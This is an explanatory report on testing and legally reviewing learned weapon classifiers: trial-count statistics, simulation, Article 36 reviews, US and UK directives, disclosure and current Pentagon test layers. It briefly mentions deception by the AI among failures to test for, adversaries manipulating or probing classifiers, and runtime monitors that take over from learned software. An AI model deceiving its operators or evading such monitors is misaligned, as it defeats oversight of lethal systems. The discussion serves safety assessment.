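Shaya suggests a precaution that does not require a better network. A weapon usually has a measurement of its viewing angle, so ordinary code can compare that angle with the nearest one in the training data for each type of vehicle and pass the image to a human analyst if the difference is too large. The drone could use the same check for altitude and time of year, but not for a new kind of net, because it has no such measurement for one.

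## How many tests would be enough?

The number of tests needed depends on how rare failures must be. Testers need 299 trials without a false engagement to show with 95% confidence that the drone's classifier mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 civilian trucks for armoured vehicles. They need almost 30,000 to show that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the claim has to hold separately in every combination of terrain, light and weather, they must repeat those trials for each one.

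### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the classifier has a chance p of a false engagement each time the drone meets a truck, so its chance of getting one truck right is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, its chance of getting n trucks right in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

Testers want n to be so large that a classifier with a false engagement rate of p or worse would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time. They set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

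n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this gives 298.07, which testers round up to 299. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3 ÷ p.

| Claim: false engagement rate is below | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The first claim is weak because, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, the drone would still attack about ten of the 980 trucks on the road considered earlier. On the road where only one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, the readable classifier needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% for 95% of its alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low would take 5,990 trials.

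"95% confidence" means that a classifier that is not good enough would pass the test at most one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the classifier is good enough.

If the testers allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

For a failure rate of p = 0.01, the probability of seeing at most one failure falls to 0.05 or less at 473 trials. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials. Testers must choose the plan in advance. If they plan for 299 trials with no failures and extend the test to 473 only after seeing one, the probability of passing a classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 100 rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If engineers retrain the model after the failure, the trial count restarts at zero.

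A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good classifiers. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, would fail the 299-trial test about 26% of the time.

Testers need separate trials for missed tanks and should record the two kinds of error separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can brake needlessly or fail to brake. It finds that an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

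### Testing every combination of conditions

If testers pick 299 encounters at random from all those the drone will meet, the result supports a claim about its average error rate. Suppose the classifier misidentifies 20% of trucks in one combination of conditions, such as a foggy forest at dusk seen from steeply above, and none in any other. If there are 240 equally common combinations, its average error rate is below 0.1%, and it has a 78% chance of passing the test.

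To rule this out, testers have to make the claim for each combination separately. With five terrains, four light levels, four kinds of weather and three sensor angles:

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations

240 × 299 = 71,760 trials

At 100 independent trials a day, that would take about two years, and the testers would have to wait for fog. That many trials would support only the weakest of the three claims. The 1-in-1,000 claim would require 718,800 trials.

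Under this plan, even a good classifier, with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every combination, would fail at least once in about 62 of the 240 combinations. A classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 100 in every combination would pass in about 12 of them by luck. Testers would probably have to allow some failures and run even more trials.

The plan also leaves out the type of truck, its load and the season. Ten types of truck alone would raise the total to 717,600. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advised Pentagon evaluators that a larger test set reduces random variation in the measured error rate but does not remove the bias from unrepresentative pictures.

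### Why video frames are not separate trials

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 300 frames of a truck in ten seconds. If each frame counted as a trial, testers could establish the 1-in-100 claim by filming a single truck. But successive frames show the same truck in the same light from almost the same angle, so the classifier will probably get them all right or all wrong. Statisticians use a rough correction:

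effective trials = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per truck − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the results for different frames of the same truck are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. At a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames give as much information as 1.1 independent trials, and even at 0.5 they give only as much as two.

Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the safety monitor as one trial, rather than each camera sample, and they warn that even successive decisions are only approximately independent. For the drone, a sensible trial is one approach to one truck, which the drone fails if it would have attacked at any point. Testers also need different trucks, places and days, because they would learn little about other trucks from 299 approaches to one truck on one afternoon.

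Similar frames cause another problem if developers split them between the training and test data. The classifier can then score well because it was trained on frames of the same truck. Smith and colleagues want assessors to check how developers divided the data by time and place.

Salako and Zhao explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) why failures often come in clusters. Inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together, and a system that reaches a region of such inputs may stay there for a while. For example, a drone that misreads reflections might encounter many puddles in a row over a flooded field.

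When an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a long run of successes can lower confidence in the system. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every success raises confidence if the assessor is sure that the trials are independent, but if there is some doubt, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls. It falls because a very long run makes it more plausible that the tests were all easy or that the testers missed failures.

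### What testing alone cannot show

The best-known arguments about the limits of testing come from aviation, where some systems must fail no more than about once in a billion flights. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with that failure rate on ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

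One proposed shortcut is to have several separately written programs vote. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. Two classifiers on the drone could both mistake the same crane truck for a tank, so testers would have to test them as a pair.

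Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude from a run without failures:

chance of surviving another t hours = hours survived so far ÷ (hours survived so far + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 3.7 times as long after the 130th failure as after the 40th, but reaching the 130th failure took almost 12 times as much testing.

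*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the formula for failure-free trials to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they really are, would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the failure-free test for them would take only 3.9 million miles, or two months.

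Adequate testing is more practical for the drone than for the airliner or the car. A well-funded test centre could run 29,956 trials in one set of conditions, so the number of conditions is a bigger obstacle than the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in some others.

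The classic limits matter more for rare, grave errors. To show that a planning tool proposes a strike on a hospital less than once in a million plans, testers would have to check about 3 million plans and find no such strike.

### Using prior evidence

A Bayesian calculation starts with how confident an assessor already is and updates that confidence with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version. The assessor states a target failure rate g, which is better than the rate p to be claimed, and the prior confidence c that the system meets the target. The calculation then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with these beliefs. After n trials without a failure:

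new confidence = c(1 − g)^n ÷ [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

In their example, the target is for driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that they meet the target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

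For the drone, suppose the target is 1 in 1,000 and the claim is 1 in 100:

| Prior confidence that the classifier meets the target | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

This approach also assumes that the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That could work for the drone's boundary rule, but nobody can verify what the classifier counts as a truck. Most of the evidence for the prior would have to come from earlier tests or from the developer's record with similar models. An assessor who uses old test results to set the prior must not count them again as new trials.

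A single failure can eliminate the reduction in required testing. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula gives about 186 million test miles if nobody dies. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion, about 20 times as many. In the most pessimistic case, cars that met the target would almost never kill anyone, so one death strongly suggests that they missed it.

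Evidence from one place can also reduce the testing needed in another. Suppose the cars have driven the 69 million miles in one city without a death. An assessor who is 99% confident that they are no more dangerous in a second city needs another 19 million miles there. An assessor who is 80% confident needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because the assessor started there 90% confident that the cars met the target. By the same reasoning, trials in a desert can replace many of those in a forest only if the assessor has very good reason to think that the forest is no harder.

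### Covering pairs of conditions

Testers need far fewer trials if they settle for covering every pair of conditions rather than every combination of four. One flight over forest at dusk in snow with a steep view covers six pairs, including forest with dusk and dusk with snow. The drone's four factors have 95 pairs, and a well-chosen set of 20 combinations covers them all. A smaller set can't, because five terrains and four light levels already make 20 pairs, and each combination covers only one of those.

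20 × 299 = 5,980 trials

The shorter plan is a twelfth the size of the full plan. It also assumes that any serious weakness comes from one condition or from two together. It may miss a classifier failure that occurs only when dusk, snow and a steep view coincide, because it includes at most 20 of the 48 combinations of light, weather and angle. Covering every set of three conditions would take at least 80 combinations and 23,920 trials.

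Testing pairs of conditions may not be enough, because software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of one kind of stress (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Testers can partly check whether pairs are enough by flying a random sample of the combinations they left out. Failures would show that pairs are not enough, but a few successes would not prove that they are.

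### Searching for failures

If the classifier fails on 1 truck in 10,000, testers who choose trucks at random will need an average of 10,000 trials to see one failure. They may find it much sooner by searching for it deliberately. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) describes DeepTest, which searches for difficult pictures by changing brightness, contrast, scale or rotation. A similar program for the drone could start with a picture of a truck that the classifier gets right, try many small changes, keep the one that raises the "armoured vehicle" score most, and repeat.

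The share of failures in such a search is not the failure rate in the field. Suppose 1% of trucks carry cranes, and testers suspect that these confuse the classifier. They try 200 crane trucks and 200 others, and count 80 and 3 false engagements. The raw rate is about 21%, but they can weight the two groups by how common they are:

(0.01 × 80/200) + (0.99 × 3/200) ≈ 1.9%

This also assumes that the testers know how common crane trucks are where the drone will fly. Salako and Muhammad note that, for rare events in traffic, such methods typically need detailed data or validated simulation models.

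A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it supports a claim of safety only if it could have found the failures that matter. For example, a program that varies only the brightness and rotation of images can't reveal whether the system misidentifies a truck with a crane on it.

### Simulating the trials

A computer that simulates one approach per second could run all 71,760 trials in 20 hours. Driverless car companies already rely heavily on simulation. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

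Testing in simulation adds the assumption that the classifier makes mistakes on simulated trucks as often as on real ones, and running more simulations does not test that assumption. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers were right.

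To validate the simulator, testers need to fly the drone past real trucks, rebuild each flight in the simulator with the same truck, light, weather and flight path, and compare the classifier's scores. Simulated images that look realistic to people aren't enough, because the classifier may respond to textures that people ignore. Comparing scores is also more informative than comparing errors, because errors are rare. If a real truck scores 0.7 and its simulated version scores 0.2, the simulator has a problem even if the drone would have attacked neither.

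Testers can use the matched trials to correct the simulated error rate. Suppose the classifier makes mistakes in 0.8% of 100,000 simulated approaches. In 300 matched trials, it makes four mistakes in the real flights and one in the simulated versions, a difference of 1 percentage point. The corrected estimate is 1.8%. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the 300 real flights, so another million simulations would barely improve it.

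A simulator that engineers have adjusted to match these flights may still be wrong in other conditions. Testers should therefore use it to predict the classifier's scores in new conditions, then fly there and compare. Doing this for all 240 combinations would lose most of the saving, so they have to assume that the simulator is about as accurate in the conditions they skip as in those they check. They should use real flights to test wet ground and camouflage nets, which are hard to simulate and likely to affect the result.

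Seif and colleagues propose combining evidence from models and tests with different levels of realism throughout development. They note that this is difficult in the Pentagon's system, where different organisations run contractor, developmental and operational tests with different objectives. A shared simulator could help connect those tests, but each organisation would need to know which version of the classifier the others had used to validate the simulator. A retrained classifier may rely on details that the old one ignored and that the simulator renders poorly, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the matched flights.

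## What must a state establish, and disclose, before fielding a learned weapon?

Before adopting a new weapon, most states must determine whether they could use it lawfully. For a learned weapon, the answer depends heavily on test results, but no treaty sets the number of trials that such a weapon must pass. States don't have to publish either the answer or the results, and they rarely do.

### The weapons review

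Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not, but Pentagon directives require a similar legal check. Buying a weapon counts as acquiring it, so a state that imports a finished drone has the same duty as the state that built it, even if the seller keeps the training data secret.

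Lawyers call this check a weapons review. The reviewer asks whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one does for blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes needless suffering. The drone would probably pass both tests, because it carries an ordinary explosive charge. Whether soldiers can aim it at military targets is harder to establish. The protocol forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. It also forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Commanders judge proportionality for each attack, so the reviewer has to ask whether they will know enough about the drone to make that judgment.

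A table of ranges and typical misses covers much of this for an artillery shell, but for the drone the answer depends on where it flies. On the patrol road, where armoured vehicles are rare, about half of the vehicles that the original classifier marks for attack are civilian trucks. At a river crossing where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are armoured, it would mark 855 armoured vehicles and 2 trucks. A reviewer might reasonably approve the drone for the crossing and forbid it on the road. No legal rule sets the share of trucks among marked vehicles at which that decision should change.

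William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers usually judge a weapon by its intended circumstances of use and need not consider others. An army that later wants to use it differently must take further legal advice. Boothby argues that testers of a system that relies on AI must reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data it will receive, as well as the task it will perform. The drone's intended circumstances therefore include its camera, its altitude and the season, as well as the type of target, and reviewers who write only "for use against armoured vehicles" leave out most of what determines the error rate.

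### Can a lawyer approve what nobody can explain?

Boothby sets out ten linked questions and leaves several open. The central one is whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system turns inputs into outputs. The system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer. This could happen with the drone's classifier if it had learned to recognise mud.

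One reply is that the law concerns what a weapon does to people, so a commander only needs to know when it works and when it doesn't. Branka Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* attributes this view to Wood and quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to follow the critical steps without knowing what every neuron does. The reply works well if an army uses a system only in the conditions in which it was tested, but less well in new conditions, where the classifier's cues may no longer be reliable. A reviewer could therefore approve an unexplained model, but for a narrower set of uses than a model whose cues testers understand.

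Marijan adds that after an unlawful strike, investigators need some explanation to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the wrong decision. They could not determine this from a test record, even a good one.

Another reply is that people also make mistakes, and make more as the pace of war increases. Boothby accepts this, but argues that armies can identify, understand and learn from human errors, while they may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI system. That is partly right. Engineers can measure the classifier's errors more precisely than a gunner's, because they can show it the same picture a thousand times, which they can't usefully do with a tired person. But they may still not find the cause, and every drone with the same weights will repeat the error until they do.

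Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree rather than forbid all autonomous weapons whose decisions nobody can explain. He points out that weapons with some of these functions already exist, and doubts that states fighting for survival would give up a large advantage. National policy would set a threshold for each use, depending on the system's task and the likely harm from a failure. On a scale of 0 to 10, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a 10, and other uses of force a high or very high score.

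A numerical scale would be hard to apply without a unit, because testers wouldn't know what to count for a score of 8. They could test a threshold such as "fewer than 1 false engagement per 1,000 trucks, with 95% confidence, in each listed combination of conditions", which takes 2,995 trials in each combination with no failures. The law doesn't set that threshold, so someone in government would have to choose and defend it.

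Boothby also wants testers to check whether the system will reliably warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. The Air Force's missile-recognition program failed to do this, assigning high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. A one-way drone without a radio link cannot warn anyone. Boothby concludes that testers must list everything that can make the system fail, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI, and must test for each. Nobody can know that such a list is complete, but a reviewer can still require testers to check every item on it, and can limit the weapon's use to conditions where an unlisted failure would do less harm.

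According to Boothby, a commander may assume that any system the state has issued is lawful within the limits the state has set. That is fair to commanders only if someone has reviewed the system. Horowitz and Kahn hold that decision-support systems are not weapons, and a state that agrees might never review its planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That is the safer approach for reviews, because a planning tool can choose far more targets than any single drone. Boothby also asks whether anyone can explain the combined output of several AI systems that feed into one another, even if each part is clear, so the reviewer needs evidence about the whole chain as well.

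### American rules and the problem of updates

In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the main rules. It requires developers to verify and validate autonomous weapons and test them under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this doesn't require someone to confirm each target. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, give the example of a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

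Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

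The current structure dates from 2023, when the Pentagon expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update to the definitions that determine which weapons go to senior officials.

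On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order also refers to eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter about the plan, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the short deadline left time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego also warned that an enemy could trigger an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, and that the host country might then restrict American bases or overflights.

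The 2023 version requires new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates, and a new senior review when the system's algorithms or intended uses change substantially. It doesn't specify how much retraining is substantial, a gap that matters especially for learned models. If engineers retrain the drone's classifier to correct its mistakes with crane trucks, the drone keeps the same task, targets and code, but most of the classifier's weights change. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this is a routine correction or a new weapon.

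Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a partial answer in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Under their bill, each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A model that engineers retrain every month would go through 36 versions in that time. Testers would have to check changes more often than officials reapproved the weapon, to ensure that critical safety features had not degraded. They would also have to confirm that engineers could quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour. Testing more often than reapproving makes sense if the test results go back to the reviewers. Otherwise, a long series of small updates, each similar to the last, could produce a classifier quite unlike the one officials approved.

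The bill would also make one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, responsible for both reviews. The under secretary would consult the vice chairman before fielding and could temporarily waive the updated legal review for a system deployed in a real conflict. Armies retrain their models most urgently during wars, so the waiver would apply when an updated review might matter most.

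### What Congress has asked for

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed the Coons-Reed bill in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law on defence policy. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise these weapons and intervene, and the systems must record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational test office would be in charge of ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

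The House draft required less. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying which commanders or operators authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final text could differ substantially from both drafts.

On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its testing provisions include changes to an alternative test pathway for certain programmes, a repository for test and evaluation, regional test hubs, and corridors for testing small drones. Better access to test sites could make it easier to find enough varied terrain and weather, which is one of the hardest parts of assessing the drone.

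The 2026 act, which is already law, gives the Pentagon two deadlines. By June 2027 it must develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, covering performance, documentation and test procedures, and by January 2028 it must assess its major AI systems. The act sets no minimum level of performance. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in development. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, qualifies, but a targeting tool for a special unit of 200 people would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

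Another section requires a security framework that addresses doctored training data and tampering. A senior committee must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern more advanced AI. The framework could make test results more trustworthy by protecting the data behind them, but neither it nor the committee's report would give a weapons reviewer an error rate.

### Britain and the United Nations

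Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review its weapons under the treaty. The Ministry of Defence adds rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a 2024 directive known as JSP 936. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, two of which bear directly on testing. One requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the other requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the systems and their outputs. When it adopted the principles, the ministry wrote that complete transparency about how each system works was neither desirable nor practicable.

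The British directive, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, while the American Directive 3000.09 concerns autonomy in weapons. A British planning tool therefore falls under JSP 936 whether or not it counts as a weapon. JSP 936 also requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Both directives let each programme decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

States also negotiate about autonomous weapons in a UN expert group that works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2019 guiding principles, the group repeated the duty to review new weapons and called on states to assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment. In 2023 it agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It added that, when necessary, states should limit the weapons' targets, duration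 and area of operation, and train operators. These limits resemble an operating envelope. Neither text sets an error rate, a number of trials or a standard of explanation.

The characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons that the group agreed on in September 2026 helps show which weapons a future rule would cover. It doesn't specify how predictable those weapons must be or what evidence a state should produce. Two states could accept it and still field drones after different amounts of testing, one after ten trials and the other after ten thousand.

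### Who sees the results

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which gives a military's own staff the information they need, from external transparency towards other states and the public. Governments find internal transparency much easier to promise. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, and 54 states had endorsed it by early 2025. It asks them to use methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which a state can do without telling anyone else.

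Article 36 is similarly inward-looking. It doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a state has carried one out. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons. Congress has gradually obtained more information than the public. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties to report to its defence committees:

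| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Each waiver, with its reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex. But the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. The reports also cover decisions rather than performance, so a committee could learn that officials had approved the drone without learning how many trucks it had mistaken for tanks.

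There are good reasons to let outsiders see more. The people who test a weapon often work for an organisation that wants to field it, and Marijan notes that suppliers can manipulate their own certification. Experts from other safety-critical fields may think of failures that military testers have missed. States also differ greatly in their ability to test. A small country that imports the drone may have no test range with snow or forest, and would have to rely on the seller's figures for a legal review that it is responsible for itself.

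The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed results. If an enemy learns that the classifier misses most tanks under one kind of camouflage net, it can use that net. Information about the training data can also help an enemy tamper with it. Even a list of civilian vehicles that the classifier confuses with tanks is sensitive, because an enemy could use those vehicles as decoys or place them where an attack would embarrass the drone's owner.

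But the same argument doesn't justify keeping everything secret. An enemy would learn much less about how to hide a tank from the number of trials, the way testers chose them, the average false engagement rate and the name of the office that approved the weapon. A government could publish those and show the detailed results to legislators or independent testers with security clearance. Secrecy about the classifier also may not last. Once an enemy recovers a working drone, it can test the model itself, while civilians living under the drone's flight path still don't know its error rate.

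### Shared standards and rival claims

Under the international validation standards that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, states would agree on what to measure, but each would run its own tests and would not have to hand over its models. For the drone, the standard might require testers to use different trucks in every trial, include places absent from the training data, and report both error rates. This would make it harder for a government to claim that a weapon is "95% accurate" based on ten seconds of footage of one truck.

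The proposal would help most among states that already trust one another. Allies could compare results, and an importing state would know what to ask the seller. Rival states, even with a common test, would still each assess their own weapons. A state could overstate its drone's accuracy to deter an attack, or understate it so that the enemy didn't prepare. It could also run the agreed test honestly on one version and field another.

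States have shared some information about other sensitive weapons. Marijan cites disclosures of arms sales, and of the number of nuclear delivery systems and the approximate number of warheads. A rival can check some of those figures by photographing missile silos from space. Photographs would not reveal a classifier's error rate, because a drone with a thoroughly tested classifier looks the same as one with an untested classifier. A soldier can also replace one classifier with the other by loading a new file.

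A rival given the classifier could test it, but could also search it for weaknesses, as the Go researchers did with their copy of KataGo's network. Inviting the rival to watch trials is less risky but proves less, because the host chooses the vehicles, the weather and the version of the classifier. A state could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file of weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the state later revealed the file, investigators could confirm that it matched the fingerprint, but they would still need evidence that the drone in question had been running it.

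For these reasons, confidence-building measures between rivals tend to concern procedures. Marijan describes a 2015 suggestion by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that states exchange information about their standards for deploying weapons and the type of human control over each. Under the American declaration, Canada and Portugal lead a working group on accountability and transparency that could develop common practices for the endorsing states. Such exchanges may show a rival whether a state requires a drone to be retested after an update, though not how accurate the drone is.

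Limits built into hardware are somewhat easier to check. Ukrainian specialists could tell from captured V2Us that the drones had no parts for remote control, but they could not work out the false engagement rate from the circuit boards. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could agree to fit every drone with a radio link for calling off an attack. Inspectors could confirm that the radio was there, but only trials could show whether the software would respond to the signal.

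## How do armed forces test learned systems now?

American testers should test a learned system in four layers: the model by itself, the model inside the weapon, people working with the weapon, and typical users in realistic conditions. Two Pentagon guidebooks from 2025 describe methods for doing this, but they are not binding. Auditors have found that testers often join a programme too late to shape it. The office that oversees operational testing has lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025.

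### The four layers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because testers struggle to generalise from any one result. The guidebook draws on a four-layer framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

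For the drone, testers would start with the classifier alone. They would run it on labelled pictures that the developers have never seen and count the results in a confusion matrix, a table of each kind of right and wrong answer. With 1,000 tanks and 1,000 trucks, it might show 950 tanks found, 50 tanks missed, 980 trucks correctly ruled out and 20 trucks wrongly marked as targets. They would also examine the data used to train the model. This layer of testing is easy enough to repeat for every version, but it does not test the rest of the drone.

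Next they test the classifier inside the drone. Suppose it needs half a second to process a picture. In that time, a truck driving at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres and may reach the spot where the classifier saw a tank. The steering software may then lock onto the truck, and the drone attacks the wrong vehicle even though each part met its own specification. Testers look for such faults in simulation first and then in flight, sometimes on an expendable substitute aircraft.

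The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this layer in more detail. One of its methods is runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the learned one and takes over if it is about to break a safety limit. Testers can give the drone a dangerous command and check whether the simpler program takes over. Like the drone's boundary rule, runtime assurance works for limits on altitude or location but not for sparing trucks.

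The third layer adds human operators. On the patrol road, the classifier marks 19 armoured vehicles and about 20 trucks. A rested operator who checks each alarm might reject 18 of the trucks and, by mistake, one of the armoured vehicles, leaving 18 armoured vehicles and 2 trucks. An exhausted operator might reject only 4 trucks and approve attacks on the other 16. Testing the classifier alone could not reveal this difference, because the classifier is the same in both cases.

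People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Testers therefore need to measure both whether people accept good advice and whether they reject bad advice. The Pentagon admits in its second guidebook that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. A short test may also miss how people's attention fades after weeks of correct alarms.

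Operational testing is the last and most realistic layer. Soldiers from an ordinary brigade might fly the drone over a range while another unit hides tanks from them. But the test usually covers only a few places and one season, and the opposing unit has less time and less reason than a real enemy to find the classifier's weaknesses. The Pentagon has traditionally held the first full operational test with weapons from an initial production run, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. If the drone attacks crane trucks at that point, engineers must retrain the classifier and testers must go back to the first layer while the factory is already building drones.

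The guidebooks have gaps where learned systems are changing fastest. The first leaves problems specific to generative AI, and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, to later editions. The second excludes decision aids that do not act physically. Neither therefore offers much specific guidance on a planning tool built on a language model. GAO also points out that Pentagon test guidance is generally not binding.

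### Learned pilots in a real F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA chose it to find out whether learned agents, programs that choose their own manoeuvres, could dogfight safely in a real aircraft.

The air-combat agents had learned in simulators, largely through reinforcement learning. An agent tries a manoeuvre, gains points for a good position behind its opponent and loses points for a crash. The training program adjusts the agent's weights so that it repeats high-scoring manoeuvres more often. In August 2020, at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. All five fights took place in a simulator that gave the agent exact information about its opponent's position.

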